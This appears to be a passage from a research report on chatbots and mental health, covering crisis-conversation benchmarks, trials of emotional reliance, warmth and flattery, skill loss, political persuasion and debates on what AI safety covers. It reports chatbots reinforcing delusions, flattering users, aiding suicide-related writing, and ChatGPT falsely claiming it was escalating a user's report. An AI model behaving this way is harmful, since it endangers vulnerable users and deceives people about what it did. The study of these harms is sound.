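These numbers are rough. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the estimates a lot. For example, if its method wrongly identified one user in 2,000 as suicidal, those errors would account for 400,000 people, a third of the total. The method could also have missed people who never stated their plans. Even the clinicians OpenAI asked to judge ChatGPT's replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

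The rows also can't be added together, because one person may appear in all three. Totals for a year must be higher than for a single week, but how much higher depends on how often the same people return. The figures don't show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed anyone. Many of these users would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have found it easier to confide in a machine first.

OpenAI already tested its models for suicide and self-harm. About six months after the April update, it added tests for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania to the standard set it runs before releasing future models. The research teams had been studying reliance since before that update.

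### Tests of whole conversations in 2026

Several outside groups have since tested how chatbots treat people in crisis. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and scored dozens of models on 14 behaviours. To make the simulated users realistic, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scanned a week of their users' chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns from them, but not the conversations themselves. This arrangement lets outsiders learn from real chats despite the privacy problem that had kept them from studying the logs, but it depends on the companies' willingness to help and on what they choose to share.

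Fried and Mills report that newer models were less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly or to reinforce delusions, but most were still too willing to help with farewell notes and suicide-related creative writing when the user was plainly in distress. Older models tended to produce harmful text without expressing concern. Newer ones increasingly recommended support while also supplying what the user had asked for, and such replies would pass a test that checks only for a hotline number.

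The Seattle company Mpathic found a similar pattern in 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, designed by 50 clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly.

In October, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), an article in *TIME*, reported on new research in which chatbots spotted distress well but often failed to refer users to resources. The study appears to be *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, each with a checklist of what a good reply would do. The checklists contain 6,901 items in all, weighted by importance. A model's score is the weighted share of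 items that its final reply satisfies.

The best of the 25 models scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. The most telling result is what Rein and colleagues call the recognition-action gap,

G = P(the reply misses at least one step toward help, given that it fully recognises the crisis)

which was 35.3% across all the models. Missing a step is a strict standard, because a reply might suggest a friend but leave out the crisis service on the checklist. In 18% of these cases the final reply offered no route to human help at all. That is about 6% of the conversations in which the model had fully recognised the crisis, which is a much smaller failure rate than 35.3%, but still a serious one for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

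The median model met 94.5% of the requirements for avoiding harmful content, but only 46% of those for calming the situation. It would get a nearly perfect score on a conventional content test. The best model met 75% of the calming requirements, so developers could evidently do better with existing technology.

*DistressBench* has its own limits. An AI model drafted most of the checklists, though clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted items and added many more. Three AI judges did the scoring, and they agreed with the clinicians somewhat more than the clinicians agreed with one another. The larger problem is that nearly all the multi-turn conversations have just three user messages, while Adam Raine's case involved months of conversation.

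Rein and colleagues collected 20 longer conversations, each about 40 turns, in which people tried to make one small Google model misbehave. These attempts succeeded in 18 conversations, and the most common misbehavior was sycophancy. This confirms that the danger is real, but 20 hostile conversations with one model can't show how often it arises in normal use.

### Should a chatbot end the conversation?

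The Raines ask why ChatGPT would refuse to reproduce a copyrighted book but go on talking to a suicidal teenager. *The Other Half of AI Safety*, a May 2026 essay, similarly asks why a request for help with a weapon stops a conversation but a suicidal crisis does not.

The answer depends on whether "stop" means refusing one request, ending the whole conversation or passing it to a human. Refusing to explain how to build a weapon protects other people, and the user loses little. In a suicidal crisis, the user is the person in danger, and ending the conversation might cut them off from the only place where they have said they are suicidal.

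Clinicians generally want chatbots to refuse information about suicide methods without abandoning the person. One of them, Dr Whiteside, argues in Psychiatric Times (2025) that chatbots must never advise on methods, because keeping people away from their preferred method is among the most effective forms of prevention. She wants chatbots to connect people with human support. For Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?*, four licensed clinicians listed five parts of a minimally adequate reply. The last is an invitation to continue the conversation, so a chatbot that ended it would fail. Rein and colleagues similarly warn that a clinically poor refusal can discourage people from seeking help.

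These objections are persuasive for a first conversation but less so after months of them. Inviting someone to keep talking is kind when they have just revealed a crisis, but it may become harmful when a chatbot does it every night for months with a teenager who is telling nobody else. Because Sentio's five-part standard applies to single replies, much of a dependent relationship could look like good care.

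Passing the conversation to a person avoids this dilemma but requires enough people to review the messages. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. Part of the difficulty is that even very accurate software would raise many false alarms. The Raines' lawyers cite OpenAI's claim that its software detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. If it were that accurate on messages both with and without such content, it would catch 499 of the roughly 500 messages per million that, by OpenAI's October estimate, contain signs of suicidal thoughts. It would also wrongly flag 0.2% of the other 999,500, or 1,999 messages. Four out of five flags would be false alarms, and a billion messages would produce about 2.5 million flags to check.

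Ending the conversation or calling the police after every flag would therefore harm many people who were never in danger. But Adam Raine's account allegedly had 377 flags over several months. OpenAI could have set a higher threshold, say 20 flags in a week from someone known to be under 18, and sent far fewer cases to its reviewers.

Such a threshold would still miss people who hide their intentions. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* cites a review in which about half of the people who died by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the week or month before their death. Adults may also object to strangers reading their most private conversations. UnHerd describes an older internet forum whose defenders argued that adults had a right to discuss suicide freely.

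OpenAI has tried involving families instead of the police. In August 2025 it promised parental controls and said it was exploring ways to alert a trusted contact. But a report covered in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) found that parents had not received the alerts that the protections for teenagers were meant to send.

According to Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, two state laws now require operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. California's also requires regular reminders to minors to take a break. A protocol that only recommends a hotline might have changed little for Adam Raine, since by OpenAI's count ChatGPT had already told him to seek help more than 100 times.

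### Missing tests or product decisions?

Tests of single outputs may have drawn attention away from what happens over a whole conversation. The Raines' lawyers, citing the GPT-5 system card, report that GPT-4o scored 100% on refusing to give self-harm instructions when testers sent one prompt at a time, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. Harder requests may explain part of the drop, but a team that sees a perfect score has little reason to look further. OpenAI conceded that its reviews of a model's general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its reviews of the risks it already tracked.

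This evidence suggests that the distraction came from the testing method. The reassuring score came from a test for self-harm, which is a wellbeing subject, rather than a test for slurs or explicit text, but the test judged one answer at a time.

The other reading is that people or software detected the harm, but the company handled the information badly. The April update fits this reading well. Staff noticed that something was off, and the company launched the update anyway because users liked it. A sycophancy test would have turned the staff's unease into a score, which managers might have found harder to dismiss. But managers who trusted a favourable A/B test over experienced testers might also have trusted it over an unfavourable score.

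In the Raine case, this reading depends on allegations. If the software really flagged 377 messages, better detection was hardly the most urgent need. Adler, who formerly worked on safety at OpenAI, reports a similar finding in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He analysed the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had encouraged for weeks to believe that he had made world-changing discoveries, and OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. This shows that the company had suitable tools, but not that it was using them on Brooks's conversations at the time. When Brooks tried to report the problem, ChatGPT falsely assured him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI.

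More research could have helped with technical faults, such as safeguards that weaken over a long conversation or a classifier that gives a dangerous photograph a score of zero. Researchers also have not settled the hardest practical question, which is when a chatbot should stop inviting a distressed person to keep talking. But such research would protect people only if the company acted on it, and in April 2025 OpenAI's existing work on emotional reliance could not delay a launch.

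Product decisions therefore explain more of the April update, and probably more of the Raine case if the flag counts are accurate. Neither case provides evidence that work on offensive text took money or staff away from work on wellbeing. The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week in May 2024 so that it could launch a day before a Google event, which would have left less time for every kind of test. Their complaint also quotes Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk and resigned days after the launch. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his own team had struggled to get enough computing power.

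## Experiments on emotional reliance and political persuasion

A month before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered users, its researchers and the MIT Media Lab published a trial of emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Loneliness and dependence are less tangible than a slur, but researchers can measure both with questionnaires and randomly assign people to different chatbots. Several trials with better comparisons have followed, and researchers have also run experiments on lost skills and political persuasion.

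### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Each participant used either text only, a voice with a distant, professional manner, or a more engaging voice. Some participants got personal topics, such as a treasured memory, some got practical ones, such as budgeting, and the rest could talk about anything. These combinations made nine conditions, with about 109 people in each. Questionnaires covered loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

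Fang and colleagues report in their revised abstract that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. An engaging voice did not measurably make people lonelier or more dependent than text did. But the trial could easily have missed effects smaller than 0.22 standard deviations, which is the smallest effect that a comparison of groups of about 327 people can reliably detect by the rule of thumb n = 16/d². The researchers also first measured dependence at the end of week one, when some might already have formed.

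Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without it. On average, participants were less lonely and socialised less at the end of the month than at the start, but either change might have happened without ChatGPT.

The most alarming-sounding result is that people who used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. But participants chose how long to talk, so despite random assignment, this correlation leaves cause and effect as unclear as a study of chat logs would.

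OpenAI's companion paper shows how easily these two kinds of evidence get mixed up. Phang, Lampe and colleagues, in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, summarised the same trial and reported that voice users were significantly less lonely and less dependent than text users, after controlling for time spent. But the assigned mode can change how long people talk. Suppose mildly lonely people would chat for an hour a day with an engaging voice, but only very lonely people would type for that long. Among people who spent an hour a day, the voice users would be less lonely than the text users even if using voice had not reduced their loneliness.

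Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary use of ChatGPT. They used automatic classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as pet names or requests for emotional support, so that nobody had to read the conversations. They followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. Most of these users triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, but a few did so in more than half. Most users' behaviour changed little during the study, though a small group became steadily more emotional with the chatbot. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in these users' lives had caused the change.

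If emotional use is concentrated in so few people, an average across 981 volunteers can hide a serious problem. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of users show heightened attachment in a given week. At that rate, a random sample of 981 users would include one or two of them.

### Warmth, flattery and two weeks without AI

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked with Hannah Rose Kirk of Oxford on a trial that changed the chatbot's personality much more precisely. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used an open-weight model, Llama 3.1, whose internal workings anyone can inspect and alter. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, through jokes, claims of feelings and shows of personal interest. They then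 added a multiple of it while the model was running:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's normal activity, v is the direction and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the chatbot is effusive, at λ = −1 it is cold and formal, and at 0 it behaves as usual. This method gives finer control than instructing the chatbot to "be warm", and participants can't override it through conversation.

The trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 89% finished, compared with 39% in Fang and colleagues' trial. The table compares people who used the warm versions (λ above 0) with people who used the cold ones (λ below 0).

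| Outcome | Difference with a warm chatbot |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

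So warmth made people more attached without making them measurably better or worse off. Unlike the MIT trial's null result, this one rules out all but very small average effects over a month, because its intervals are narrow. The appeal of warmth also faded. People found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. A developer who collects ratings after a single conversation would therefore overestimate how much people want a warm chatbot in the long run.

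Attachment peaked at a moderate dose, λ = 0.5, and fell when the chatbot became too effusive. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 had a warmth equivalent to λ = 0.28, so commercial chatbots were already more than halfway to the dose that produced the most attachment.

The researchers also looked for a pattern that psychologists associate with addiction, in which someone wants a thing more while liking it less. They found it in 23% of participants, but a quarter would have shown it by chance if each person's wanting and liking had drifted up or down at random. The difference between the randomised groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one extra person showed the pattern, an increase of about 4 percentage points. There was one extra person for every 11 given a warm chatbot and emotional topics instead of a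 cold chatbot and political topics. Showing this pattern is still a long way from a clinical diagnosis of dependence.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested flattery in a similar way. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Participants with the flattering chatbot reported slightly less satisfaction with real-world social contact than those with the neutral one (5.51 vs. 5.70 out of 7, d = 0.20), though they spent as much time with other people as before. They also became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one.

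*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports a live experiment in which one conversation with a flattering chatbot about a conflict left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They were also more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. These are stated intentions, and people may behave better or worse than they said when they next see the other person.

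*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary chatbot use makes people lonelier, which the results above don't settle. The study paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning them to stop for 14 days or for one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 services. Compared with the one-day break, the 14-day break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and led people to meet others in person more often, but it had no significant effect on their mood or broader wellbeing. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had started asking friends or colleagues for help they would normally have got from it.

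The loneliness result is plausible but fragile. The 95% interval implied by its p-value of 0.028 runs from about −0.19 to −0.01, which nearly includes zero. About 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, perhaps because the one-day group had been promised a much smaller bonus. Statistical corrections for this difference in dropout gave similar results. Participants also knew which group they were in, and someone paid to quit AI may expect to feel more sociable.

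The heaviest users in this trial gained no more from stopping than anyone else. This also casts doubt on the simplest reading of the MIT correlation, that time spent with chatbots makes people lonely, because the heaviest users should then have gained most. People who had held an account for longer did gain more, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may have become more embedded in their routines.

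### Evidence of benefit

Chatbots can also relieve loneliness, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment, texting daily with a human peer worked better than texting with a chatbot, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

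These findings are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, because a chatbot can make a lonely evening easier and still, over months, replace some of the small requests for help through which people keep in touch. Kirk and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. Warm chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation but not their emotional health after a month.

Design probably matters too. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a six-week study in which students assigned a wellness app ended with better emotional and general wellbeing than students without it. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, an app whose AI coach encourages users to connect with other people and not only with AI. Training a general assistant to get good ratings doesn't specifically reward that behaviour.

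### Lost judgement and lost skills

Anthropic has studied a different harm, in which people rely on a chatbot's judgement instead of their own. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that risked leading a user to believe something false, adopt the chatbot's moral judgements in place of their own, or let it make personal decisions for them. Claude rated the conversations and summarised groups of them so that the researchers did not have to read private chats.

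The most common kind of severe case, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or invented information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

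Most of these cases are potential rather than confirmed harms, because researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what the user did next. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users had sent romantic messages that Claude wrote, then returned to say "it wasn't me". Many others may have regretted such a message without telling Claude.

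The rates are best treated as rough. Over 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. If a person rated a conversation moderate and Claude rated it severe, that counted as close agreement, so this check is a poor guide to how accurate the severe ratings are. The analysis also treats each conversation separately, so it would miss someone who asks for a little reassurance every night for a year.

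Users gave conversations with moderate or severe risk more thumbs-up ratings than average, and this kind of signal had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a model that Anthropic uses to judge answers during training would discourage the behaviour. Claude wrote 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts, and the judging model picked the best answer to each. The answers it picked were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as answers picked at random, so training on its choices would do little to fix the problem.

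Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as a loss of autonomy only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values. They do not count losing the ability to navigate by the stars after getting GPS, for example. But losing a skill can do harm even when it leaves a person's judgement intact, for instance if a programmer can no longer find the faults in AI-written code.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin randomly allowed some of 52 software developers to use AI during a learning task, then tested everyone without it. The AI users scored 17% lower (d = 0.738, p = 0.010) and had not finished the task significantly faster. Those who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

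The effect is large, but the sample is small. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, so the true effect could be modest or very large. The experiment also tests whether people fail to learn a new skill, not whether they lose one they already have. A test given after one task can't show how much an experienced developer would forget after years of using AI. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, accepts that nobody has shown that AI erodes skills across a population, and argues that current data couldn't reveal it if it did. Companies can see people using AI for skilled work, but not whether those people are getting better at it.

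### From one changed opinion to an election

Political persuasion is easier to measure than dependence. A researcher asks people how far they agree with a statement, has some of them discuss it with a chatbot, and asks again. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), a large study published in *Science*, used this approach to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive. The researchers varied the model's size, the training it received after learning to predict text, and the rhetorical strategies in its instructions. They also tried tailoring arguments to a person's demographic data or existing views.

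According to the summary in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), tailoring had only a small effect compared with the other changes. This is partly reassuring, because people often fear a chatbot that knows each voter's weak points. But it also means that a propagandist could train a model to argue well and do without personal data. The evidence is mixed, however, because Akbulut and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles persuaded them more than unmatched ones. Tailoring might help a little in both settings and still matter less than training.

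*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that chatbots could beat skilled human persuaders in written conversation. The same ability can do good, as in an experiment Hackenburg and colleagues cite, where conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

An election involves several steps that these experiments leave out. Participants are usually paid to read the chatbot's arguments, while most voters would never start the conversation. The average score on an opinion scale can also rise because many people agree slightly more with a policy, without any of them changing their vote. A simple model makes the steps explicit:

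share of votes changed = r × s × k × c

where r is the share of voters who have the conversation, s is the share of those whom it persuades on the issue, k is the share of those still persuaded on election day, and c is the share of those who vote differently as a result. Suppose that 5% of voters have the conversation, it persuades 10% of them, 40% of those stay persuaded, and one in five of those changes their vote. (These numbers are invented.) The result is 0.04% of votes, or 400 in every million.

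That would decide only a very close election, and a rival campaign with an equally good chatbot could cancel it out. Another reason for caution is that 59 randomised experiments on political advertising found small effects regardless of the context, message, sender or receiver. But a popular assistant is quite different from an advertisement. If half of all voters asked the same chatbot about politics and it leaned the same way with all of them, the estimate would be 4,000 votes per million under the same other assumptions, and there might be no rival campaign to counter it.

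Measuring the last step directly would take a huge trial. In the invented example, the conversation changes the votes of 0.8% of the people who have it. Detecting that effect in a close two-party race would require about 62,500 people in each group, all of whom would have to report their votes truthfully. The researchers would also be trying to change the result of a real election, which an ethics board might reasonably refuse to allow. So researchers can measure the effect on one person's opinion at moderate cost, but they mostly have to estimate the societal harm from assumptions.

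### Who can run these studies

Money is not the main obstacle to trials of emotional reliance. Fang and colleagues paid $100 to each person who finished, or about $98,000 in total. Zhao and colleagues paid at most about $40,000. Staff and computing cost more, but these are small sums for a large AI company, and a university could cover them with a grant.

Access to specially configured accounts and usage records is harder to buy. The MIT team could give participants such ChatGPT accounts because OpenAI was a partner in the study and employed several of its authors. Zhao and colleagues, who had no such partner, screened 7,900 people on a recruitment website, accepted only those willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and relied on them to share records of their ChatGPT use. Only 326 of the 625 participants did so for the follow-up. A study of dependence most needs people who can't imagine two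 weeks without a chatbot, but they would probably have turned down the offer.

Kirk and colleagues avoided asking a company for help by using an open-weight model, but it was far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The UK AI Security Institute, which grew out of the British taskforce that Lazar and Nelson mentioned in their complaint, was founded mainly over worries about advanced AI, yet it ran one of the best trials of attachment to chatbots. Sharma and colleagues make a similar connection by linking users' loss of judgement to a scenario in which humanity gradually loses influence to AI. In these two cases, concern about catastrophic risk seems to have brought people to research on wellbeing rather than taking them away from it.

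AI companies have users' conversations but lack much of what else they would need to study emotional reliance. OpenAI did not routinely record users' gender or earlier experience with AI, and Phang and colleagues thought users should have to opt in to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing. Google DeepMind also recruited paid volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 of them talk to a chatbot about relationships for five days, and found that participants' sense of closeness to it depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them.

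Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to study changes over the previous year, Sharma and colleagues had to use conversations that users had rated. Risky conversations became more common in that sample, but users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and the mix of users giving ratings may have changed. The team published its prompts and rating scales so that other companies could repeat the analysis on their own chatbots, but outsiders can use them only on conversations they already have.

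Fan proposes randomly varying whether the AI gives users answers, hints or feedback, and linking their usage records, with their consent, to independent tests of their abilities. The same design would work for loneliness, with a questionnaire in place of the ability tests. A university could do the testing, but the AI company would have to supply the records and let researchers change how its product behaves.

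## Proposals for what AI safety should include

Researchers disagree about whether loneliness is a safety problem. Some want AI safety to cover every harm from AI, and others want it to focus on catastrophe. A group of British safety specialists would include damage to a user's mind but leave out damage to society. If loneliness is a safety problem, an AI company has more reason to change its product so that researchers can study it.

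### The Safety Conception

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or deployment of AI systems. They call this the Safety Conception. It includes studies of hateful outputs, trials of emotional reliance and plans for controlling a superintelligent machine.

They expect many AI safety researchers to agree with the definition when asked, but complain that the same researchers often act as if it were false. They explain this using the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a manifest concept, which people think they are applying, and an operative concept, which actually determines how they use a word. For example, an employer may believe it looks for "talent" while in practice hiring graduates of two universities.

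According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, "AI safety" in practice often refers only to preventing catastrophes caused by future systems. They point to a 2021 paper in which Dan Hendrycks and others defined machine learning safety as making the technology more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Wikipedia's entry on AI safety starts with accidents and misuse of all kinds, but it also says the field is particularly concerned with existential risk.

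This evidence consists mostly of definitions and mission statements, which reflect what people profess more than what they do. Catastrophic risk is central to the community's stated beliefs, but it was the main subject of only 1.3% of the papers counted in *Whose Safety?*. The share that mentioned harm to people stayed near 11% while the field grew more than thirtyfold, and 37% of the abstracts described no harm at all. Some of those papers might not count as AI safety under the Safety Conception, which depends on what a project aims to do.

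The definition excludes research on whether a government has the right to let software decide benefit claims, which is about legitimacy, and research on compensating victims, which is about justice. It also excludes research on how AI could help people flourish, because that research seeks a benefit. A project can still belong to several fields at once.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge a definition of AI safety by whether it explains what the field's standard topics have in common and whether it helps to reduce harm. They think a definition limited to catastrophe does badly on both. Most technical work uses existing models, which produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because their training text contained such material. If two teams ran the same experiment on a current model, the narrow definition would count it as AI safety only for the team that linked its results to future superintelligence.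 A company could also use the narrow definition to advertise its concern for safety while resisting rules about the harm its products do now.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies and reduces hazards in systems such as aircraft. Google DeepMind's proposal to test models, users and society in three layers drew on that discipline. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not object to its methods, but they argue that requiring those methods would exclude from AI safety both philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power and proposals to license the training of very large models.

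They recommend that research on social and catastrophic harms appear at the same conferences, that AI companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders consider projects that make no claim to reduce catastrophic risk.

### The case for putting catastrophe first

Roytburg and Miller trace the focus on catastrophe to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued that superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, so alignment research had to come first. Yudkowsky argued that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and cause human extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre of this work, still holds a similar view. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, quotes the institute's statement that "extinction from AI is a live possibility" and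 that development should stop until researchers have solved alignment.

The argument from scale is based on multiplying the probability of a harm by the number of deaths it would cause. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected number of deaths is then 80 million, far more than anyone attributes to chatbots today.

Irreversibility adds to the case. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes recoverable catastrophes from existential ones, where "learning from failure becomes impossible by definition". OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update within days and write a new test, but nobody could withdraw an AI that had permanently taken control. Researchers would therefore have to solve the problem before the first failure. This contrast applies to societies more than to individuals, since no later test could undo Adam Raine's death.

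Another argument is that few people work on catastrophe, so each extra researcher achieves more. If the benefit of research grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers n, then

benefit = V × log n

and one more researcher adds about V/n, where V is the importance of the problem. A problem with 100 researchers would gain ten times as much from a newcomer as an equally important one with 1,000. The 28 papers on catastrophic risk in *Whose Safety?* seem to support this argument, although much of this work appears outside conferences. But the same argument helps the other side, because Chalkidis and Søgaard found hardly any papers on wellbeing at the main technical conferences. A shortage of researchers is therefore a poor reason to prefer catastrophe to wellbeing.

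A narrow field also has clearer priorities, because a team that must prevent every possible harm doesn't know where to start. People with no special interest in extinction make this point too. John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's institute for AI ethics, complained after the 2023 AI safety summit that "safety" had come to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the American workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retrain workers who had lost their jobs.

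*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says that some researchers in practice limit AI safety to catastrophic harm, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and so leave out psychological harm from sycophancy. But psychological harm could also reach that threshold. Roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and if chatbots caused the deaths of one in 500 of them, that would be 2,400 deaths. The definition would exclude these deaths only if it also required them to come from a single event.

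Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that under their definition, work on catastrophe loses only its automatic priority. It will still take priority if it prevents more harm than other work. They suspect that it doesn't, and argue that in that case reserving the field for catastrophe leaves people less safe.

This is persuasive as long as somebody can judge merit. In the invented example, a research programme that cut the risk of extinction by a thousandth would save 80,000 expected lives, and one that cut it by a millionth would save 80. Nobody can tell in advance which effect a given programme will have. Researchers running a trial of emotional reliance, by contrast, can measure an effect within months. Reviewers who distrust guesses would favour the trial, and reviewers who take the largest numbers seriously would favour work on catastrophic risk, so the two sides would repeat their disagreement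 when scoring proposals. Reviewers who prefer measured benefits could even end up favouring toxicity research again, because its results are the easiest to measure.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also make their case easier by comparing a field that ranks projects purely by how much harm they would prevent with fields that restrict which projects can be chosen. The unrestricted field is bound to do at least as well. In a real field with a broad definition, researchers might rank projects by fashion or convenience, and the field could then do worse than one with a narrow but sensible focus.

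### Psychological harm in, systemic harm out

In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) propose widening AI safety to include psychological harm but not systemic harm. They work at the University of York, several of them at a centre for the safety of autonomous systems. Their discipline has traditionally tried to reduce the risk of physical harm to people, property and the environment to an acceptable level, where risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. They define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress. Systemic harm, such as racial bias in access to healthcare or the erosion of democratic norms, is roughly what this report calls societal harm.

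They draw the line between psychological and systemic harms based on what risk assessment can do. An assessor has to identify a harm, analyse its causes and likelihood, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. Psychologists already have questionnaires that measure distress, and mental health professionals could advise on causes, much as outside specialists did when safety engineers began to consider environmental damage. There is also a legal precedent in Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, which defines harm as "physical or psychological". Systemic harms are harder to assess because they take years to develop, depend on politics and culture, and don't show up in a model's outputs.

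Fearnley and colleagues use a deliberately low threshold for psychological harm, which counts frustration and sadness. A higher threshold, such as a psychiatric diagnosis, would miss much of what users experience. A chatbot that annoys users can still be safe, because a safe system only has to keep the risk of harm acceptable. How much distress is acceptable is hard to decide, and they leave that to the risk assessment.

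One proposal is to adapt a method called bow-tie analysis. The assessor draws a diagram with an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Controls that might prevent the event go between the causes and the event, and controls that might limit the damage go between the event and the consequences. In the proposal's example, the event is a toxic reply, insufficient monitoring is a cause, and psychological harm is the consequence. More adversarial testing might prevent the reply, and a limit on how much a person can use the chatbot might reduce the harm.

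In this diagram, offensive text and wellbeing are parts of one problem. Fearnley and colleagues cite a case in which Google's Gemini answered a question about American households by telling the user, "Please die." Preventing such replies protects users' mental health, so the York proposal gives little support to the idea that the two kinds of work inherently compete.

Their line is harder to apply to mass emotional reliance, which harms individuals and society at once. The method still works for a single user. Reliance has no obvious moment to put in the middle of the diagram, but an assessor could choose the point at which the user stops seeing friends. The causes would include the chatbot's very warm personality, and the preventive controls would include making it less warm. Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold chatbots already provides some of the necessary data.

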